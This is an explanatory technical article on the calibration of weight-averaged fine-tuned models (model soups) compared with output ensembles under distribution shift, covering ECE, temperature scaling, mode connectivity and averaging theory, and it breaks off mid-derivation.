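# Calibration of weight-averaged and weight-interpolated fine-tuned models under distribution shift

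## Calibration, distribution shift and two ways of averaging models

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks into one by taking the mean of each parameter across the networks. They must have the same architecture, so that every parameter in one has a counterpart in the others. The method works best when the networks started as copies of one pretrained model and were then trained further on a particular task, a step called fine-tuning. The combined network is often more accurate than the individual networks, especially on data that differ from the fine-tuning data.

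A classifier should be calibrated as well as accurate, meaning that its probabilities should match how often its answers are right. For example, a hospital that uses a network to read chest X-rays and sends the doubtful cases to a specialist relies on the network's probabilities to identify those cases. Running several networks and averaging their outputs, an older method that takes more computation than averaging their weights, usually improves both calibration and accuracy. It is much less clear whether averaging the weights also improves calibration.

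### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier with $K$ possible answers turns an input $x$ into $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per answer, called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and its confidence is the probability it gives to that class. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, so the confidence is 0.88. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98, because confidence depends on the differences between logits and not just their order. The same applies to language models, where the classes are the possible next tokens or the options in a multiple-choice question.

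Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They tested networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. A small, old network (a 5-layer LeNet) was close to calibrated, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy. They think this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

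### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ test predictions by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, take the distance between mean confidence and accuracy within each bin, and average those distances, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

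Here is a made-up example with 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Distance | Share × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.085, or 8.5 percentage points. Without binning, mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.735 and accuracy is 0.65, so the signed confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is also 0.085.

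The two figures agree because the model is overconfident in every bin. In that case $|\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{conf}|$ is just $\mathrm{conf} - \mathrm{acc}$ each time, the weighted bin confidences add up to the overall mean confidence, the weighted bin accuracies add up to the overall accuracy, and

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

If some bins are overconfident and others underconfident, the ECE no longer equals the size of the signed gap. For example, if the middle bin's accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.70, its accuracy and confidence still differ by 0.15, so the ECE is still 0.085. But 74 predictions are now correct, and the signed gap is only −0.005. The ECE is always at least as large as the size of the signed gap.

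The identity matters because a model that is overconfident throughout can reduce its ECE either by becoming less confident or by getting more answers right. A method that raises accuracy and leaves confidence unchanged will therefore look like a calibration method.

### Bins, and measures without bins

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Equal-width bins are simple, but large networks make most of their predictions with confidence near 1, so one or two bins hold nearly all the predictions and the others hold so few that their estimates are noisy. Equal-mass bins, often called adaptive ECE, put the same number of predictions in each bin. This steadies the estimates but makes the bins very wide where predictions are sparse. With either method, overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel, which hides errors. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset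 shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) name the dependence on binning as a major limitation of ECE, along with its sensitivity to small test sets.

ECE has a worse problem. A classifier for ten equally common classes could ignore its input and always answer "class 1, probability 10%". It would be right 10% of the time and score a perfect ECE of zero. For this reason careful papers also report at least one of two other measures. For test example $i$ with true class $y_i$, they are

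$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i,y_i}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. (Some papers also divide the Brier score by $K$.) Neither needs bins. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Log loss punishes confident mistakes much harder: a true class given probability 0.5 costs 0.69, one given 0.01 costs 4.6, and there is no upper limit.

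However, both measures mix calibration with accuracy. A weight average with a better Brier score than its parent models may be better calibrated or may simply make fewer mistakes, and only the ECE or the signed gap, reported with the Brier score, can help distinguish the two.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2 and 0 from the earlier example become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73. Dividing by a positive number keeps the order of the logits, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

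The fitted $T$ is the value that gives the lowest log loss on a held-out set of labelled examples. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this simple method cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, and that of a 152-layer network from 5.5% to 1.9% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Those figures rest on an explicit assumption by Guo and colleagues that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the model's average log loss on the held-out set equals the average expected if its own rescaled probabilities had generated the labels. This equality is not guaranteed to hold under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the fine-tuning data.

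Suppose a model has 80% accuracy and, after temperature scaling, 80% mean confidence on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, its accuracy falls to 60% but its mean confidence falls only to 72%. The signed gap is 12 points, so the ECE is at least that large. A higher temperature would close the gap, but choosing it requires labelled examples from the new distribution, and the same temperature would leave the model underconfident on the old one.

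Accuracy and calibration normally both deteriorate under distribution shift, according to a large 2019 comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner or wildlife photographs from new locations. They found that adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the temperature improved calibration on the shifted data, presumably by raising the temperature. On several tasks, this worsened calibration on the original data, sometimes substantially.

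### Reference and shifted test sets

Experiments on distribution shift compare one model on two kinds of test data. The reference distribution is the one the model was fine-tuned on. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, prefer this term to the more common "in-distribution" because some of the models they test have had no training on it at all. For images the reference is usually ImageNet, and five other test sets supply the shifts:

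- ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of the original ImageNet test set
- ImageNet-R, with paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes
- ImageNet-Sketch, with sketches in place of photographs
- ObjectNet, with objects in varied scenes, of which 113 classes overlap with ImageNet
- ImageNet-A, with natural photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong

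Papers often average their results over the five test sets, which can hide differences between them, since a near-copy of the original test set poses a different challenge from a collection chosen for its difficulty. Other studies use synthetic shifts, such as blur or changed contrast. These are easier to produce and to grade by severity, but findings on them do not always carry over to natural shifts.

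Much of the interest in averaging comes from how fine-tuning affects accuracy on such data. CLIP, which was pretrained on captioned images from the web, can classify ImageNet images without fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues list one large version at 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 73.3% on average over the five shifted sets. Training a new final layer on ImageNet raises the ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowers the average on the shifted sets to 71.8%.

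Text has no equally standard collection. Researchers usually train on one dataset and test on another with the same labels, for instance by fine-tuning a sentiment classifier on film reviews and testing it on reviews of kitchen equipment.

### The two averages

Take $k$ networks with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and write $f(x, \theta)$ for the logits that a network with parameters $\theta$ produces on input $x$. An output ensemble runs every network and averages the results:

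$$p_{\text{ensemble}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f(x, \theta_i)\bigr)$$

This version averages probabilities. Some papers average the logits and apply softmax afterwards, which gives a different confidence. A weight average moves the mean inside the network:

$$p_{\text{average}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(f\Bigl(x, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

When the $k$ networks are independently fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, their weight average is called a model soup. Soup methods differ in which copies they include. Another version interpolates between the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_1$, giving $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta_1$, where $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model).

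At inference, an ensemble of $k$ networks needs $k$ times the computation and memory of one network, while a weight average needs only as much as one network. Training takes the same computation for both. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned 72 copies of a CLIP model in one search over training settings. An output ensemble of all 72 would take 72 passes per image, while their weight average would take one.

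If fine-tuning changes only the last, linear layer, averaging the models' weights gives exactly the same logits as averaging their logits, because the logits are a linear function of the changed parameters. The two methods can differ when fine-tuning changes other layers, because the logits are not linear in those layers' parameters.

### Why averaging weights works at all

Because of that nonlinearity, there is no general reason to expect the midpoint between two good networks to be good. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, the first feeding the output with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. Swapping the units along with all their connections gives a second network that computes exactly the same function, but its first unit has output weight −1 and its second +1. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both output weights zero, so the averaged network outputs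 zero for every input.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{55109}$ such reorderings for a ResNet-50. There is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random starts to share the same ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that reorder one network's units to match another's. After reordering, they could interpolate between the weights of independently trained ResNets with no loss of performance along the path on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, but still with some loss on ImageNet.

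The test for whether two networks can be averaged is to walk the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier between parameters $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two ends:

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} \mathcal{E}\bigl(tW_1 + (1-t)W_2\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathcal{E}(W_1) + \mathcal{E}(W_2)\bigr)$$

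Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random initialization, changing only the data order and the random data augmentation. For all but the smallest network, error on the path between the two trained networks rose to the level of random guessing, so a shared initialization is not enough to connect them. They then had each pair share the first part of training before separating. The barrier disappeared when the pair shared the first 3% of training for a small network on CIFAR-10, and the first 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

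Fine-tuning is an extreme case of sharing the first part of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on chest X-rays, photographs and drawings. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from random weights. On clip art, the two fine-tuned networks were 178 apart in parameter space, compared with 822 for the pair trained from random weights. Part of the reason, according to Crisostomi (2026) in *Model Merging*, is that pretraining has already fixed the arrangement of the units, so unit 17 in one copy still corresponds to unit 17 in the other.

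Models fine-tuned from the same starting point can still be separated by loss barriers. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports such barriers between text classifiers fine-tuned with different data orders and different starting values for the final layer. The groups separated by these barriers also behaved differently under distribution shift. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) perturbed networks at chosen points in training and measured how far they drifted apart. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, but stability varied widely between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it for language models. Evidence from image classifiers may therefore transfer imperfectly to text.

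Connectivity also does not establish calibration. Frankle and colleagues measure the barrier in error, so a flat line means that averaging preserves accuracy. The averaged network's confidence could rise, fall or stay the same along that line without changing the error. An output ensemble needs $k$ forward passes, while a weight average needs one. Does the weight average also match the ensemble's calibration?

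## Benchmark studies of output ensembles under shift

Weight averages are usually compared with output ensembles. The ensembles' reputation for good calibration comes from benchmark studies, in which researchers train many networks, apply several methods to them and measure how well calibrated the resulting probabilities are on data unlike the training data.

### Corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this sort. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested both on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, covering 16 types of corruption (such as Gaussian blur) at five intensities. Each ensemble contained ten networks trained on the same data from different random initializations. The baselines included a single network, the same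 network with temperature scaling fitted on clean held-out data, and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time and averages the predictions over many passes.

On lightly corrupted images, the methods had similarly low ECE. Accuracy and calibration worsened for all of them as corruption increased, but the ensembles had the lowest ECE and highest accuracy at the higher intensities. The temperature-scaled network had low ECE on clean images, but its ECE rose steeply with corruption. Ovadia and colleagues also tested ensembles of up to 50 networks. Larger ensembles did better, but five networks gave most of the benefit, which is one reason later studies tend to use three to five.

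The ranking of methods varied by dataset. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a distribution over each weight did better than ensembles under strong shift, but it was hard to train on larger problems. On a set of 37 million records of advertising clicks, shift was simulated by replacing category values with random ones. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of replacement, but dropout overtook them once more than 60% of the values were random. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score on these records than using the network without it.

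### Natural shifts and pretrained models

Those networks started from random weights, and most of the shifts were artificial. The 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues also included fine-tuned models, and most of its shifts were not artificial. Its eight tasks range from 2 to 345 classes. In one, models are trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two others, where the staining differs. In another, they are trained on photographs and tested on clip art, paintings and sketches. For each task, the researchers trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five foundation models such as CLIP, which are large models pretrained on broad data. They then formed ensembles by drawing three of the trained models at random.

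In Roschewitz and colleagues' study, the ensembles had lower ECE under shift than their members did on average, with or without recalibration. The results also depended on whether recalibration came before or after averaging. The gain was larger in the Brier score, partly because ensembling also improved accuracy. The study plots these gains but does not tabulate them, so their size is less clear than their direction.

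Pretraining also had a large effect. The fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, even when those used a strong recalibration method. When the architecture was held fixed to rule out model size as the cause, the pretrained version was still better calibrated. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best calibration overall. Model soups also need a pretrained start, so their ingredients probably have some of this advantage before averaging.

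### Linear probes under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favorable result for ensembles on satellite and aerial images. The researchers froze the weights of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. On top of each encoder, they trained linear probes, each a single linear layer that assigns the image to a class. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from five probes trained on the same encoder with different random seeds.

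They then added synthetic clouds to the test images of four classification datasets, at severities from 1 (about 20% of pixels under cloud) to 5 (full cover). Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became heavily overconfident. The table shows the effect of ensembling on six of the encoders, where a negative change is an improvement.

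| Encoder | Pretrained on | ECE of one probe, severity 3 | Change with ensemble | ECE of one probe, severity 5 | Change with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-Base | satellite images | 0.44 | −0.093 | 0.62 | −0.182 |
| Clay V1.5 | satellite images | 0.50 | −0.051 | 0.73 | −0.153 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 | satellite images | 0.59 | −0.026 | 0.70 | +0.027 |
| ResNet-50 | photographs | 0.27 | −0.030 | 0.39 | −0.027 |
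| ViT-L/16 | photographs | 0.21 | −0.012 | 0.35 | +0.007 |
| MobileNetV3 | photographs | 0.27 | +0.006 | 0.44 | +0.020 |

Averaged over the 15 encoders with ensemble results, ensembling the five probes lowered ECE by about 0.02 from 0.33 at severity 3, and by about 0.03 from 0.48 at severity 5. At severity 5, calibration worsened for six of the 15 encoders, and even OLMo-Base, which improved the most, had an ECE of about 0.44.

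This result probably does not contradict the two earlier studies, because these ensembles are much weaker. The five probes share one encoder, so if cloud distorts the encoder's output, all five receive the same distorted input. Networks trained separately from end to end can make different errors.

The changes in the table also mix the effect of averaging with that of the fitting procedure, because Lehmann and colleagues fitted the single probe using L-BFGS with a penalty on large weights and the five ensemble probes using AdamW. At severity 5, the Prithvi ensemble's Brier score was 0.066 worse than the single probe's. Averaging alone cannot cause this, because the Brier score of averaged probabilities is never worse than the average of the members' scores. The five Prithvi probes must therefore have been worse, on average, than the single probe.

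### Ensembles and single models of equal performance

That inequality has an exact form, which Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use to argue that ensembles are less special than they look. Write $p_i$ for the probabilities from model $i$ and $\bar p$ for their average over $k$ models. On any test example,

$$\text{Brier}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{Brier}(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert p_i - \bar p\rVert^2$$

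The last term measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class in a two-class problem. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.7, which has a Brier score of 0.18. The disagreement term is the difference, 0.08.

Abe and colleagues found that the members of five-network ensembles disagreed more on shifted images because each network was less certain on them. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the amount of disagreement was almost the same. This counts against a popular explanation for the 2019 results, that the extra disagreement on unfamiliar data supplies a warning no single model can give.

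They also compared ensembles with better single models. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly the same Brier score as one wider network (a WideResNet-18-4), about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a later reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.76 between their improvements on CIFAR-10.1.

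The broader test used 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Abe and colleagues plotted performance on the reference data against performance on shifted data for each model and for ensembles of four. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single models in accuracy, log loss and Brier score. A single model's ECE on the reference data was a poor predictor of its ECE under shift, so they used a related measure, the square root of the expected squared calibration error. By this measure, ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single models with similar calibration on the reference data.

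Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single models that performed equally well on the reference data, and found that these single models tend to perform about as well as the ensembles under shift too. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier doubled the number of filters in their single networks and seen no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium to high shift. The two results are compatible, because ensembles outperform their own members and making a single network bigger doesn't reliably bring it up to the ensemble's performance.

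The results of Abe and colleagues matter for weight averaging because they indicate that a single network, which is what a weight average is, can in principle be well calibrated under shift without combining several separate predictions. They don't establish that averaging weights produces such a network, since a soup can gain accuracy without its confidence changing to match.

### When ensembling makes calibration worse

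Ensembling usually raises accuracy and lowers mean confidence. Both changes lower the signed confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy), so ensembling helps calibration when the members are overconfident and can hurt it when they are not. For example, if hypothetical models with 80% accuracy and 88% mean confidence form an ensemble with 82% accuracy and 84% mean confidence, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2. If the same models had started with 80% mean confidence, equal changes would leave the ensemble with 82% accuracy and 76% mean confidence, making it underconfident by 6 points.

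In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) added Mixup to three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each time, accuracy improved but ECE got worse. Mixup is a form of data augmentation that trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. These soft labels discourage confident predictions, which often makes a single network better calibrated. On CIFAR-100, however, the networks trained with Mixup were already underconfident, and ensembling made them more so. Label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in each label from the true class to the others, caused the same problem, especially when the smoothing was strong.

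The harm to calibration varies. On ImageNet, adding Mixup to a four-member ensemble raised its ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. When Wen and colleagues applied Mixup only to the classes on which the model was overconfident at that point in training, ECE fell to 1.5% and almost all of the accuracy gain remained. Augmentation can also improve calibration, however. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports that giving each member a different augmentation and mixing in some unaltered images improved both calibration and accuracy, on familiar and shifted data.

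Under shift the effect can reverse, because overconfidence tends to grow with the shift, and a model that starts out underconfident needs a larger shift to become overconfident. The 2025 study by Roschewitz and colleagues fits this reading. Without recalibration, ensembles whose members were trained with label smoothing and a penalty on confident predictions were much better calibrated on shifted data than ensembles of ordinarily trained members, but their ECE on the reference data was worse on five of the eight datasets. Comparisons of soups with ensembles therefore need to state how the members were trained, since soft labels alone can change which of the two looks better calibrated.

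### The missing weight averages

None of these five large comparisons, from Ovadia and colleagues to Lehmann and colleagues, tested a weight average. Wen and colleagues come closest. They mention stochastic weight averaging, which averages weights saved during one training run, as a popular method related to ensembling, but they test only methods that average predictions.

In most cases the omission was unavoidable. The ten networks in the 2019 ensembles had different random starts, and averaging the weights of such networks usually produces a model that doesn't work. The triples in the 2025 study are even less suitable. Its 420 models work out to one for each combination of task, training loss and architecture or pretrained start, so three members trained with the same loss always differ in architecture or starting point, and the weights of a CLIP model can't be sensibly averaged with those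 of a model pretrained in some other way.

The published gains are therefore the wrong baseline for a soup, which should be compared with the output ensemble of its own ingredients. Those ingredients are fine-tuned from one pretrained model, so they probably disagree less than networks that share no starting point. By the identity above, less disagreement means a smaller Brier gain from averaging outputs, so the ingredients' ensemble may well be easier to match than the ensembles in the benchmarks.

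The satellite study is the exception, since weight averages of its probes are easy to make. Because a probe is a single linear layer, the weight average of five probes would have the same confidence as an ensemble that averages their logits. Lehmann and colleagues averaged probabilities, so their figures don't directly apply to the weight average. Anyone with the saved probes could run the comparison in minutes, but the results would not show how fine-tuned encoders behave.

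For those models, the benchmarks do not settle the question either way. A useful test would be to fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model, average their weights to make one model and their outputs to make an ensemble, and measure ECE, the signed gap and the Brier score of both on the same shifted data. Following Abe and colleagues, the test would also include a single model that performs equally well on the reference data, to check whether any gain in calibration comes only from better accuracy.

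## Theory of why averaging weights and averaging outputs give different confidence

Output ensembles are usually less confident than their members, partly because the highest averaged probability cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. This limit does not apply directly to weight averaging, which does not average probabilities.

### Averaging probabilities lowers confidence

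Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue that ensembling can harm calibration because averaging predictions generally lowers confidence. They trained 30 networks on each of three image datasets. The individual networks were underconfident on CIFAR-10, overconfident on CIFAR-100 and close to calibrated on Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs. Averaging the predictions lowered confidence in all three cases, so it improved calibration only on CIFAR-100.

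To see why, suppose the ensemble predicts class $c$. Each member gives $c$ some probability, which cannot exceed that member's own confidence. Averaging over $k$ members gives

$$\max_j \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_j p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability member $i$ gives to class $j$. The ensemble is on the left and the members' mean confidence is on the right. The two are equal only when $c$ is the top class of every member.

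With two classes, A and B, a model's probabilities depend only on the margin $m$, which is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The probability of A is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Here are three pairs of models and the confidence that results from averaging each pair's probabilities or logits.

| Margins | Probabilities of A | Members' mean confidence | Average of probabilities | Average of logits |
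|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and +4 | 0.982, 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| +4 and +1 | 0.982, 0.731 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.924 |
| +4 and −2 | 0.982, 0.119 | 0.931 | 0.551 | 0.731 |

In the last row, the second model predicts B with confidence 0.881, contradicting the first model, and the ensemble is close to undecided. Averaging the outputs of two models that agree exactly does not lower confidence, so the drop comes from disagreement between the models.

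Rahaman and Thiery make the same point using entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which is larger when the probabilities are more spread out. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. In the last row of the table, the two models have a mean entropy of 0.23, while their averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes.

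### Calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses this inequality to show that an ensemble of calibrated members is underconfident if it is more accurate than its members are on average. When every member is calibrated, the members' mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. The ensemble's mean confidence is no higher than that, so it falls below the ensemble's accuracy by at least the ensemble's accuracy gain over its members. Wu and Gales prove a version for each confidence level separately, which requires the ensemble and its members to assign that confidence to the same inputs. The argument for overall means doesn't need this assumption.

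An ensemble of calibrated models can be underconfident even when it is no more accurate than its members. Suppose two models each use a different clue about the same input, and each clue is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each model has a confidence of 80%, so both are calibrated. They agree on 68% of inputs, where they are right 94% of the time but their average confidence is still 80%. On the other 32%, the averaged probability is 50%, so the ensemble's prediction is a coin flip. Overall, the ensemble is right 80% of the time, but its mean confidence is 70%.

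For two-class problems, the 2020 preprint of *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* has an exact formula for the effect. It uses a score named deviation from calibration (DC), which some algebra reduces to

$$\mathrm{DC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c - a)(2c - 1)\bigr]$$

where $c$ is the confidence of a prediction and $a$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the signed confidence gap with extra weight on confident predictions. It is positive for overconfident models, negative for underconfident ones and zero for a calibrated model. For the average $\bar p$ of $k$ models, with $p_i$ the probability that model $i$ gives to the first class,

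$$\mathrm{DC}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i - p_j)^2\bigr]$$

In the example of the two clues, both models have a DC of 0 and their average has −0.058.

The last term measures the same disagreement as the term in the Brier score identity. With two classes the two terms are equal, so disagreement lowers the Brier score and pushes the ensemble toward underconfidence by the same amount. Rahaman and Thiery's results for networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images show both effects. As the ensemble grew from one network to 15, the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432, while the ECE rose from 7.3% to 13.9%.

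Their cleanest test used all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. The individual networks had 70.8% accuracy and the ensemble had 78.4%.

| Members | ECE of one network | ECE of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| As trained (overconfident) | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| After temperature scaling each one | 2.1% | 13.2% |

Most early papers on ensembles studied the situation in the first row, and Rahaman and Thiery blame this for the belief that ensembles are automatically well calibrated. Even in that row, overconfidence alone cannot explain the ensemble's ECE of 5.9%. The members' ECE of 9.8% means that their mean confidence was at most 80.6%. The ensemble's mean confidence was therefore also at most 80.6%, only 2.2 points above its accuracy. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the ensemble was below 1, which raises confidence, so averaging probably lowered confidence too far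 and left this ensemble underconfident.

In another of their tests, ensembling worsened calibration even under distribution shift. They trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy Mixup and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise. Ensembling raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6%, but it also raised ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%. The noise had evidently not made these networks overconfident enough for ensembling to improve their calibration.

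Averaging predictions can also worsen calibration when the members are sampled from around a weight average. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights visited late in training, samples networks from it and averages their predictions. For SWAG networks trained with Mixup on CIFAR-100, this averaging raised ECE from 3.3% to 5.5%. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still ranks ensembles of independently trained networks as the strongest baseline, but adds that their advantage narrows once the members are calibrated.

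### Averaging logits

Many papers on weight averaging, including *Model soups*, compare the weight average with an ensemble that averages logits. Averaging logits is the same as taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Some papers add the logits instead, which, as *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) points out, is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Adding and averaging always give the same predicted class, but they give different confidence. For example, if two members have margins of +4 and −2 on a two-class problem, averaging gives a margin of +1 and a confidence of 0.731, while adding gives a margin of +2 and a confidence of 0.881. Either method works for comparing accuracy, but a paper that compares calibration has to specify which one it uses.

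With two models and two classes, a logit average is always at least as confident as a probability average. It can also be more confident than its members are on average, as in the second row of the earlier table (0.924 against 0.857). The guarantee that ensembling lowers confidence therefore applies only to averaged probabilities. When members contradict each other, averaging logits also lowers confidence, but by less than averaging probabilities does.

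With three or more models, averaging logits and averaging probabilities can also predict different classes. Suppose three models have logit margins for class A over class B of +4, −1.5 and −1.5. The average margin is +0.33, so the logit ensemble predicts A. The models' probabilities for A are 0.982, 0.182 and 0.182, which average to 0.449, so the probability ensemble predicts B. One very confident model outweighs two moderately confident ones when logits are averaged, because logits have no upper limit, while a probability can't exceed 1.

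Dividing every member's logits by the same temperature $T$ before averaging them is the same as dividing their average by $T$, so it can't change the class a logit ensemble predicts. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) warns that it can change the predicted class when probabilities are averaged instead. For example, dividing the three margins above by 4 gives probabilities of 0.731, 0.407 and 0.407, which average to 0.515, so the probability ensemble now predicts A.

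Which method is more accurate depends on whether the confident members, which get extra influence, are right more often. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), ensembles of audio and video models classify clips from the CREMA-D dataset. Averaging logits gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging probabilities gave the lowest, and calibrating the models before averaging their probabilities fell in between. This ranking may not hold for model soups, whose ingredients are much more alike.

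### A weight average matches an ensemble to first order

The main theoretical reason to expect a weight average to behave like an ensemble comes from *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA). The paper compares SWA with Fast Geometric Ensembling (FGE), an earlier method that also saves several networks from one training run but averages their predictions instead of their weights.

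Let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be the saved weights, $\bar w$ their mean and $\Delta_i = w_i - \bar w$ the distance of each from the mean. Let $f(w)$ be one number that the network computes for a fixed input, such as the logit or the probability of one class. If the weights are close together, a Taylor expansion around $\bar w$ gives

$$f(w_i) = f(\bar w) + \langle \nabla f(\bar w), \Delta_i\rangle + O(\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2)$$

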